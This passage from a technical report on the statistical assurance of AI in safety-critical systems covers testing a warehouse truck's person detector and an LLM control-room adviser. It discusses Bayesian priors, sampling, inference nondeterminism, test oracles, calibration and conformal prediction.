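For Case A, let θ be 0.9, ε be 10⁻⁵ and *p* be 10⁻⁴. The result reaches 95% after about 8,300 encounters without a miss, or 15 days of fleet operation instead of eight weeks. If the team is only 10% confident in the goal, it needs about 57,000 encounters, nearly twice the ordinary requirement. Zhao and colleagues find a similar pattern for self-driving cars. To show that such a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a team needs 275 million miles without a fatality by the ordinary method,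 69 million with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

If the team in Case A started with 95% confidence in the goal, the formula would require no test. The case for less testing is therefore only as strong as the grounds for the prior. Zhao and colleagues expect those grounds to come partly from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A team could argue this way for a truck with a well-understood scanner, but it is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence that a neural network on its own misses fewer than one person in 100,000.

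No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the stated goal. If the team in Case A says nothing about miss probabilities below 10⁻⁵, the worst prior gives those values zero probability, so even a billion encounters without a miss would not support a limit of 10⁻⁶.

A failure also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the team adds the belief that no detector can miss fewer than one person in a million. After a single miss, the team needs about 54,000 encounters in total to reach 95% confidence again, more than the 47,400 it would need without any prior. The worst case is now a detector that either almost never misses anyone, which makes the observed miss very unlikely, or has a miss rate just above the limit.

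Less detailed records can make this worse without anyone noticing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares an assessor who knows whether each error was a miss or a false alarm with one who knows only the number of errors. Both assume that the total error probability cannot be zero. When the better-informed assessor sees one miss, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because a good classifier might be one that makes only false alarms, and the miss would rule that out. The assessor who knows only the number of errors can regain confidence with further testing.

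Case A's log should record misses and false alarms separately from the first day, even though the second assessor got a more favourable result from a vaguer record. Salako and Muhammad treat that result as potentially dangerous optimism, because the missing detail could have undermined it. If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of error separately, the result of the better-informed calculation also recovers.

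A related mistake is to use one worst-case prior for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and that confusing them leads to optimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) provides the separate calculation needed to predict operation without failure.

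Prior confidence can also support a gradual introduction, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. They estimate that, with a justified prior, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. A maker might test for 10⁴ hours, release enough systems for 10⁵ hours of use in the first year, and use that year's record to justify a larger second year. Koopman, a safety engineer whom they cite, rejects bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and points out that early users face a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face more risk but consider the practice ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. In a warehouse, the prior is therefore also an ethical matter, because the people who walk among the first trucks have usually not chosen to be early users.

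### Assumptions about the test data

All these figures assume that the test encounters come from the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must sample at random from an accurate profile, and that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Consider a detector that misses 1 upright person in 20,000 and 1 crouching person in 20. If 1% of people crouch, its overall miss rate is more than five times the limit, and it has less than one chance in ten million of passing a properly sampled test of 29,956 encounters. If the team records encounters only in aisles where nobody crouches, its chance of passing rises to 22%.

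The formulas also assume that encounters are independent. Suppose the team's 29,956 encounters involve only 100 workers, and whether the detector misses a worker depends entirely on the worker's clothing. The team has then effectively tested only 100 cases. If the detector missed none of the workers, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 3% of such workers. Real encounters fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so a test report should give the number of different people, shifts and places as well as the number of encounters.

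Salako and Muhammad accept that successive decisions by the same software are at best approximately independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that conservative Bayesian methods don't need to assume independence. An assessor who states some doubt about independence will get a weaker claim that more honestly reflects their uncertainty.

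Correct labels are hard to obtain because reviewers have to notice each miss. If they overlook half of the misses, a test that appears free of misses supports a limit of only 2 × 10⁻⁴. If they wrongly record a miss in 1 of 1,000 encounters, a perfect detector will appear to have about 30 misses in the test. Reviewers therefore need to re-examine every apparent miss and a sample of the apparent successes. They should not start from labels proposed by the detector, since they may then overlook the same people it missed.

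Some labels depend on events that never happened. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor brakes a vehicle and nothing bad follows, this does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on their model. In Case A this problem mostly affects false alarms, because the camera recording can usually show whether a person was in the truck's path.

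Test results apply to the version of the model that was tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a car maker replaces a version that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the maker is certain that the new version is no less safe, the old miles count in full. If it is 99% sure, the new version has to drive about 19 million more miles. If it is 80% sure, the new version has to drive about another 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. This is because the case for the first version rested on strong confidence that it met the safety goal, while the case for the second rests on a weaker belief that it is no less safe than the first. The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to another city.

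Finally, the team must not use the test set to choose or tune the model. Suppose it trains 20 candidate detectors, all exactly at the limit, and tests each on separate data. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. It is worse to reuse the same data and retrain on the missed images, because the next detector may pass by having learned those images. A safe arrangement is for a separate group to hold the test data, use it once on the final candidate, and collect new encounters if that candidate fails.

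### Why boundary values do not transfer

Testers of conventional software can often use far fewer tests because they know where programmers make mistakes. If a controller must shut a valve above 80 °C, they test 79, 80 and 81 °C. They include 80 °C because a programmer may have written "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". The program follows the same instructions at 90 °C as at 100 °C, so one test above 80 °C can represent that whole range.

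A neural network has no such written limits. An ODD might allow light levels between 50 and 1,000 lux, but a network that passes tests at both ends may still fail at 400 lux with low sun shining through a loading door. The network's boundary between "person" and "no person" lies in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and nobody knows where in that space it is.

Researchers have tried to adapt another conventional measure, code coverage, to neural networks by counting how many neurons a set of tests activates. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons do not have clear meanings as program variables do, and they find only a weak correlation between such coverage and defects. Deliberately difficult tests still help find faults, but a team cannot turn the number of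 failures into a miss probability because the tests do not follow the operational profile.

### Simulating rare conditions

Random sampling from the profile is slow for rare conditions. In Case A, people crouching in good light account for 1% of encounters, or 2,000 a year across the fleet. A test without misses takes a year and a half if the limit for them is 10⁻³, and 15 years under the uniform limit of 10⁻⁴.

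Simulation can produce those encounters much faster. In importance sampling, engineers simulate the rare condition more often than it really occurs and correct for this afterwards. They weight each miss by the real probability of that encounter divided by its simulated probability, then add up the weighted misses and divide by the number of simulated encounters. If half the simulated people crouch instead of 1%, each miss of a crouching person counts as 0.02 and each miss of anyone else as 1.98. The team learns more about crouching people from each run, but less about everyone else.

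The weights correct only for how often conditions occur, not for a simulator in which crouching people are easier to detect than real ones. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed data, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic for the network. A team can compare simulated and real performance by staging real encounters. If the detector misses nobody in 299 of them, the team can exclude a real miss probability above 1% at 95% confidence. But a detector that misses 1 person in 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing this check, so passing would not confirm a simulated miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

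Simulation can therefore produce far more test data than road or warehouse tests, but its results should carry less weight than real ones. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. They suggest using successful simulation to strengthen the prior belief, then testing that belief in real operation. This is probably the best use for simulated warehouses too, because the team then has to state openly how far it trusts the simulator.

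### Estimating each situation separately

Real data can also reveal conditions in which the system performs poorly, if the team keeps the results for each condition separate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for doing this with field data, for example from a detector that runs without controlling the vehicle. The method divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain, night", and counts successes and failures in each. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, the method splits each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

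CUBICS reports an expected success rate and an uncertainty for each situation. In its standard setting, the uncertainty is 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations. It then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall result. In a synthetic test with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles but stayed less certain for the rare situations.

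Herd and colleagues also applied the method to YOLOv12, a current object detector, using 10,000 street images from the BDD100K driving dataset. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
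| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall rate doesn't show the poor result in fog. CUBICS gives the same 65.3% when it combines the situations, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total, because it accounts for the lack of data in some situations and the team's imprecise knowledge of how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues place the fog result among those that need more testing, but the existing data may already justify a stronger conclusion. If the 22 people were independent cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the detector's success rate in fog would be about 45%, well below the overall rate. However, the people may come from only a few images, which would make the evidence weaker.

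The results were fairly stable under different starting assumptions. Changing the prior success rate from 10% to 90% moved the estimate for fog from 22% to 28% and hardly changed the estimate for clear days. Wrongly sorted images had a larger effect. When the researchers moved even a small amount of evidence from clear days into the fog category, the apparent success rate in fog rose visibly. A warehouse that used the method would therefore need reliable records of light and posture.

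The expected rate is not a substitute for a confidence limit. With the standard setting, the expected miss probability after *n* encounters without a miss is 1/(*n* + 2), which meets the limit in Case A after 9,998 encounters. At that point, there is only a 63% chance that the true miss probability is within the limit. To reach 95%, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss in each situation the claim is meant to cover.

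This requirement becomes prohibitive as the number of situations grows. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, most of which would have little data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also note that the method treats all misses within a situation alike, gives old data as much weight as new data, and cannot account for situations that nobody has defined. For Case A, the method is most useful for showing where to collect more data or forbid the trucks to drive.

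### A two-step proposal for guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues want to show that, with probability above 1 − δ, an AI component's error probability in operation is at most ε, which is a stronger result than an estimate for each situation. They argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for AI-based systems, and they propose a two-step method. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, including how its parts interact, and then examine the AI component in detail.

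Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network alone can support such a statement, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups the network's recorded decisions by similarity and encloses each group in a "box" of good or bad behaviour. It accepts new decisions that fall into a good box and rejects those that fall into a bad one. The method gives two statistical bounds, one on the error probability within each box and one on the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs to the confirmed boxes. They leave combining these bounds to future work.

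Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools suggested for the boxes, needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) observations. With the limit from Case A, ε = 10⁻⁴, and δ = 5%, that is 150 million in each box, against 29,956 with the formula for a test without misses. Even that formula requires a lot of data when there are many boxes. If there are 100 and the team wants 95% confidence that all of them meet the limit, a simple way to combine the claims is to require 99.95% confidence for each. This takes about 76,000 encounters per box and 7.6 million in total, or 38 years of fleet operation. A practical version of the proposal would need a way of combining the bounds that requires less data, or a risk target that tolerates higher error rates in rarely used boxes.

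## Testing systems whose answers vary from run to run

If an AI adviser samples its answers, testers need to run it repeatedly on the same plant data and test it on many different plant states. They often also have to judge whether a free-text recommendation is right.

### Sources of variation and the cost of removing them

Engineers usually make the choice of words random on purpose, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Engineers can also keep the random choice but fix the seed, the number the computer uses to generate it. Both measures cost nothing, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them brittle because they work only on exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature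 can also change the average accuracy.

Answers can still differ at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that word.

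Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to Zhu (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. To fix this, the lab used batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

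The fixed order is slower. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced the text a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% reduction when only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. LLM-42's method generates text with the fast routines, checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two differ. *MarginGate* (2026) runs this check only where the choice between words is close. CoRun's method keeps the fast routines and pads each batch to the same size while generating text, which produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

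These losses matter more to a cloud provider than to a control room. An adviser that answers a few questions an hour can run on the plant's own computer, one request at a time, so no other request affects the calculation, but the plant then pays for hardware that is idle most of the day. CoRun would suit this setup badly, because it becomes slower than the batch-invariant kernels when there is a single active request and a lot of padding.

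CoRun's guarantee also lapses if the hardware, the kernel version or the number format changes, so a plant that replaces a graphics card would have to check repeatability again.

Answers can also vary for reasons outside the model. If one sensor updates every second and another every five, two requests half a second apart may contain different combinations of readings. The team can instead use a time-stamped snapshot of all sensors, though the data will be slightly older. An adviser may also call other software, such as a maintenance database, whose reply changes or arrives too late. Testers can record the replies and replay them, but then they no longer test what happens when the database fails. An adviser that remembers earlier conversations may answer the same question differently depending on what was said in them. Starting afresh each time prevents this but discards useful history. Alhazmi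 (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, lists the model's recent actions in every request, which makes the history part of the recorded input.

Training adds variation through the model's random starting values and the order of the data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the two effects separately. Freezing one model removes this variation until the next retraining.

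### Repeatable answers can be wrong

Engineers find the cause of a failure more easily if they can reproduce it, but a repeatable answer is no more likely to be right. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models fault-diagnosis tasks at temperature zero and sent each request twice. In one case from a simulated chemical plant, Qwen 3.8 named the same wrong fault both times.

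A model that gives the same answer on every run can still be hard to predict, because a small change in the input may change that answer. In a test with data from a semiconductor machine, Kim started from 23 correct diagnoses. Repeating the requests changed none of them, but adding one sentence that suggested a wrong diagnosis changed six. The test covered only three models and 20 cases, but it is a good reason not to treat identical answers to a repeated request as evidence that a model's advice is stable.

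Asking several times and taking the most common answer has a similar weakness. It reduces errors on plant states where the adviser is usually right, but increases them where it usually gives the same wrong answer. If all the wrong answers for a plant state are the same and the adviser is wrong in 10% of runs, a vote among three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time. If it is wrong in 90% of runs, the vote is wrong 97.2% of the time.

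Removing the variation can hide a useful warning. An operator who gets two different recommendations from the same data knows that at least one is doubtful. At temperature zero the operator sees only one, even if the model assigned the other almost the same probability.

### Sampling inputs and repetitions separately

Suppose the team in Case B compares three advisers that are each right 99% of the time. The first fails about once in 100 runs on every plant state. The second fails half the time on one state in 50 and never on the rest. The third always fails on one state in 100 and never on the rest. If the team runs 1,000 states once each, it will see about ten failures from each adviser and cannot tell them apart.

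Wang splits the variance of such results into two parts:

total variance = variance between inputs + average variance between repeated answers to the same input

When each answer is either right or wrong, the total variance depends only on the average accuracy, so it is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for all three advisers. If an adviser gets an input right with probability *p*, its repeated answers to that input have variance *p*(1 − *p*). For the adviser that fails half the time on one state in 50, this variance is 0.25 on those states and 0.005 averaged over all states. The remaining 0.0049 of the total is variance between inputs.

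| Failure pattern | Variance from repeated answers | Right at least once in 10 runs | Right in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state, 1 run in 100 | 100% | almost 100% | 90.4% |
| 1 state in 50, half the runs | 51% | 99.998% | 98.0% |
| 1 state in 100, every run | 0% | 99% | 99% |

The chance that at least one of ten answers is right matters only if somebody can recognise the right one. If the operator may act on any of them, all ten have to be right.

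The adviser that fails half the time in some states still scores well on this stricter measure when the results are averaged over all states. In one of those states, it has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten runs but only a 0.1% chance of being right every time. A plant can stay in such a state for a whole shift, and an operator who asks ten times will almost certainly get wrong advice at least once. Test results should therefore include the worst inputs and their failure rates as well as the mean.

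To find those inputs, the team could first run each of the 1,000 states five times. The adviser that can fail anywhere will fail at least once on about 49 states, the one with half-failing states on about 19, and the one with fixed errors on ten. The team could then run each of these states another 60 times. On average, the first adviser will fail less than once per state, the second 30 times and the third all 60 times. Only the new runs should count towards the failure rates, because the team chose these states for their earlier failures. Five runs will often miss less frequent failures. A state that fails in one run out of 20 has a 77% chance of passing all five.

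Repetitions cannot replace different inputs. With *N* inputs and *R* runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√(variance between inputs / *N* + variance between repeated answers / (*N* × *R*))

For the adviser that fails half the time in some states, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.10 percentage points if every run uses a new state. The standard error rises to 0.23 points with 1,000 states run ten times each, and to 0.70 points with 100 states run 100 times each. Repeated runs on the same input therefore do not count towards the number of different inputs required to show a low error limit.

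*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), which examines how language models respond to random noise, warns against measuring stability by how much the overall score changes between runs. In its example, the variation in the score fell from about 7% with 50 test items to 2.3% with 1,379, although the model's stability on each item was the same. A supplier could therefore make an unstable adviser look stable by using a larger test set.

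Repeated runs help most when a team compares two advisers on the same inputs. Both tend to do badly on the same inputs, so much of the variance between inputs cancels out. Wang estimates that two models tested separately on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them task by task and averaging over repeated answers reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

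### Deciding whether an answer is right

All these calculations need a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. For the detector in Case A, the oracle is a label showing whether a person is in the picture. Advice such as "reduce the feed by 10% and check the level sensor" is much harder to judge, because several other actions may be just as good.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by restricting the possible answers. Alhazmi's model has to choose one of 12 diagnoses and one action from a fixed set, and a simulation then shows whether the plant stays within its limits for 48 hours. Fixed options make the answers easy to count but don't cover situations that the designers left out. The simulated outcome can also hide errors. In 60 episodes that required no action, the models intervened in 42, and the plant came to no harm in 41 of those. *ADMITBench* (2026)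 suggests a common format for judging proposed industrial actions and has so far demonstrated it in two profiles.

Expert reviewers can judge free text, but they make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the true error rate is *e*, and the reviewers catch a share *s* of the wrong answers and wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct ones. The error rate they report will be

*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

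In Case B, *e* is 0.5%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and reject 0.5% of correct answers, they will report an error rate of 0.9%, nearly twice the true rate. A team that knows *s* and *f* can correct for this, but the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the team believed *f* was 0.8%, it would calculate a true error rate of 0.12% from the same reviews. Experts therefore need to re-examine every rejected answer, as with the detector's apparent misses, but here without knowing the first verdict.

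Metamorphic tests check that related inputs give related outputs, so they need no known correct answer. For example, the adviser should recommend the same action whether the pressure appears in bar or kilopascals, and a higher reactor pressure with all else equal should not lead to less cautious advice. An adviser that is consistently wrong passes such tests, so they can reveal errors but not establish an error rate. They can also raise false alarms when answers vary by chance. Kim's method corrects for this by taking the rate at which initially correct answers become wrong after the input is changed and subtracting the rate at which they become wrong when the same input is repeated.

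An automated grader, usually another language model, makes it affordable to judge thousands of repeated answers. The formula for expert reviewers also applies to a grader, but the grader may miss the same errors as the adviser and accept the same mistake every time. Kim cites earlier work on reading tables in which a language-model judge with no reference answer often failed to choose a better version than the first draft. A team can test a grader with answers that experts know to be wrong. If the grader rejects all of 59 such answers, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 95% of errors of that type. The claim does not extend to errors the experts did not think of.

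### Language models in control rooms

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the CISA guidance on operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It allows AI recommendations that support operators, so it does not rule out the adviser in Case B. But if the operator confirms every recommendation, the adviser is in effect making the safety decisions.

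CISA advises operators to test AI on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. The guidance is voluntary, and its testing advice does not specify how many inputs or repetitions to use.

Alhazmi is much more optimistic. The study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, and resembles Case B except that the model acts without an operator. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes, whereas basic control failed in 15. Across four configurations of three models, three of 156 episodes ended in an automatic shutdown. Alhazmi concludes that these results contradict the view that language models are too random for use in or above a safety-critical loop.

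The evidence is too narrow for that conclusion. The 39 episodes cover 13 situations, each run with three sets of sensor noise, and the model gave one answer per decision. The closest test to a repetition was a rerun without the safety checks, which again succeeded in all 39 episodes. This suggests that chance rarely affected the outcome in these situations, but there were only 13 of them. Even if they were a random sample of abnormal situations, 13 successes would rule out only a failure rate above 21% at 95% confidence. Protective functions that engineers had already built were also enough to resolve these situations, and a simple table of rules achieved the same outcome. Alhazmi does not compare the model with human operators or claim a safety integrity level.

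The study's diagnosis score counts an episode as correct if the model names the right fault at any point, with up to 12 attempts. In one episode, GLM-5.2 first recognised the fault, then changed its diagnosis and drove the plant to a shutdown, yet the episode's diagnosis counts as correct. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) similarly found that models struggled to identify faults consistently from sensor data, but that the best ones eventually succeeded by narrowing down the options. Eventual success may be good enough for a household appliance, but in a plant, someone may already have acted on the earlier answers.

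Kim tested single answers on the same simulated plant. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 85% of Alhazmi's episodes but, based on Kim's counts, in only about 53% of Kim's tests. The scoring rule explains only part of this gap, because the tasks also differed in their faults, the information provided and the reasoning effort.

Kim also tested whether language models could use a conventional diagnostic model well. The seven language models averaged 64.7% alone and 77.4% when they could see its diagnosis, but the diagnostic model alone reached 83.3%. The main problem was that the language models often didn't use correct diagnoses. They failed to correct their answer in 140 of the 295 cases where only the diagnostic model was right, and they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 99 cases where only the language model was right.

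These averages combine models that behaved in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but kept only 3 of 12 correct answers when the diagnostic model was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers and accepted none of 15 corrections. A plant that already has a working diagnostic model should therefore test the exact combination it plans to install and compare it with the diagnostic model alone.

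## Confidence scores, calibration and prediction sets

If confidence scores reliably identified an AI component's doubtful answers, operators would only need to check those. However, Adelard advises operators not to rely on the scores, and rules out treating them as probabilities or basing reliability calculations on them. Developers may train the model to produce the score, derive it from the strength of the output signal, or measure how stable the output is on similar inputs. In almost all cases, the score depends on the component whose errors it is supposed to reveal.

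Engineers can make confidence scores more useful either by comparing them with outcomes and correcting them, or by using them only to rank cases and estimating the probability of error from recorded data.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its scores agree with the observed share of correct outputs, so that about 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. To check this, engineers sort recorded outputs into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct outputs. Suppose the detector in Case A has reported a person 1,000 times:

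| Range of scores | Reports | Average score | Share that were people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct outputs against the average score. A perfectly calibrated model gives points on the diagonal. Here two of the three points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

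ECE = 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.041

Engineers can correct the scores, for example by displaying 0.70 where the detector computes 0.80, but this does not make the detector better at distinguishing people from pillars. A detector that gave every report a score of 0.851, the overall share of correct reports, would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would be useless for picking out false alarms. The check also covers only reports. A worker the detector misses has no score, so good calibration in this sense is no evidence about how many workers it misses.

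A system can also have a low ECE and still be dangerously overconfident in rare conditions. Suppose the adviser in Case B makes 20,000 recommendations, gives each a score of 0.995, and is wrong 100 times. Its ECE is zero. But if 60 of those errors are among the 200 recommendations it makes during plant start-up, it is wrong 30% of the time then. An operator who trusts the score during start-up underestimates the risk of error by a factor of 60.

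The team can check calibration for start-up separately if it knows that start-up matters and has enough data. Checking very high scores takes as much data as directly testing the same error limit. For a score of 0.9999, this means about 30,000 outputs without an error.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, which works with any trained model.

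Suppose the adviser in Case B also diagnoses plant faults and gives each possible fault a confidence score. The team wants 99% coverage and has 999 recorded cases with known faults, none of which were used in training. For each of these calibration cases, the team calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the adviser's confidence in the true fault. If the adviser gave the true fault 0.95, the score is 0.05, and if it gave the true fault only 0.10, the score is 0.90. A high score means that the adviser was badly wrong.

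The team sorts the results from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted error rate. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th result. If the threshold is 0.80, the prediction set for a new case contains every fault with a confidence of at least 0.20. For example, if the adviser gives 0.70 to a stuck valve, 0.25 to a failed sensor and 0.05 to a leak, the set contains the stuck valve and the failed sensor.

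The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new case's result is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, provided no two results are equal. The set contains the true fault exactly when that result is among the 990 smallest, which has a probability of 99%.

The argument works even if the confidence scores are poor, but the sets become less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are random noise and each set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

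In Case A, the method sets the braking threshold. For each of 999 recorded encounters, the team notes the highest score that the detector gave the person while the truck still had time to stop. If the truck brakes at or above the tenth-lowest of these scores, it will on average miss at most 1% of people, which is still a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁴.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With any one set, the real coverage can be higher or lower. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) includes a short proof of how much it varies. Converting each result to its percentile in the true distribution gives numbers that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The real coverage is the 990th smallest of 999 such numbers, which follows a beta distribution with parameters 990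 and 10.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of this distribution is α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), which gives a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets lead to coverage between 98.4% and 99.5%, and 46% lead to coverage below 99%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean, and that the lower tail of the distribution determines how often a team gets a calibration set that leads to low coverage.

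A safety claim should allow for a calibration set that, by chance, makes real coverage lower than intended. If the team uses the 995th smallest result instead of the 990th, it can be more than 95% confident that the real coverage is at least 99%. However, this makes the prediction sets larger or, in Case A, causes more needless stops.

For the detector's limit of 10⁻⁴, the team needs at least 9,999 encounters with people and has to set the braking threshold at the lowest score any of those people received. As in a test without misses, this leaves a 37% chance that the real miss probability exceeds the limit, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 encounters. Unlike such a test, this method can use the same encounters to set the threshold and support the claim.

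### Coverage in rare conditions

Coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose crouching people make up 5% of encounters. If the detector covers 85% of them and 99.74% of everyone else, overall coverage is 99%, but three-quarters of the people it misses are crouching.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual input with finite data and no assumptions about the data's distribution. The paper concentrates on cases in which a classifier is confident but wrong. Its method adjusts the prediction sets using the classifier's confidence and a trust score, which measures how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. In experiments on several image datasets, the method generally improved coverage within groups, but it does not guarantee coverage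 for each group.

Prediction intervals can meet their coverage target overall but miss it where a factory most needs them to be reliable. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of a chemical product's quality, using data from about 1,200 batches made over five years. The 90% prediction intervals reached their target across all batches. But when the batches were divided into 20 equal groups by measured quality, coverage fell below 90% near the upper control limit, the plant's internal boundary for an acceptable batch.

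Gao and colleagues treated a 90% interval that crossed a control limit as a warning. These warnings caught about 80% of the batches that turned out to be outside the limits, compared with only 1.9% for single-value predictions. A 90% interval therefore did not mean that the plant would catch 90% of bad batches. Wide intervals also cross the limits for some good batches, so a plant has to count false alarms as well.

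A team can guarantee coverage for known groups by calibrating each one separately. For 99% coverage, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases, and for 99.99%, at least 9,999. If 5% of encounters involve crouching people, the fleet in Case A takes a year to collect 9,999 such cases.

The truck would also have to determine a person's posture before it could select the right threshold. It can measure the light with a separate sensor, but it has to get the posture from the same image that the detector may be misreading. Using the lowest braking threshold for everyone is safer, though it causes more needless stops.

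For a classifier, engineers can set a separate threshold for each label and include in the prediction set every label whose score passes its threshold. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that in factory inspection, a system with one common threshold may never catch a rare defect and still meet its limit on average error. Separate thresholds, however, give uninformative sets for rare defects because there is so little data on them. The paper's method instead controls the average error across groups of items and gives severe defects more weight. This makes better use of scarce data, but a good result for one group can still offset a poor result for another.

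Adaptive prediction sets are designed to be larger for harder cases and smaller for easier ones. For each calibration case, the team ranks the possible faults by confidence and adds up the confidences from the top until it reaches the true fault. This total is the nonconformity score. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this avoids the simpler method's tendency to give hard groups too little coverage and easy groups too much. The guarantee still holds only on average, so they recommend measuring coverage separately for each group and each set size, and looking at the lowest value.

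### Conformal risk control

Prediction sets treat every error alike: the right answer is either in the set or not. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) considers this often inadequate for inspection. Conformal risk control instead limits the average loss, a number that expresses how bad each error is. The team gradually makes the system more cautious until

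(total loss on the calibration cases + largest possible loss) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

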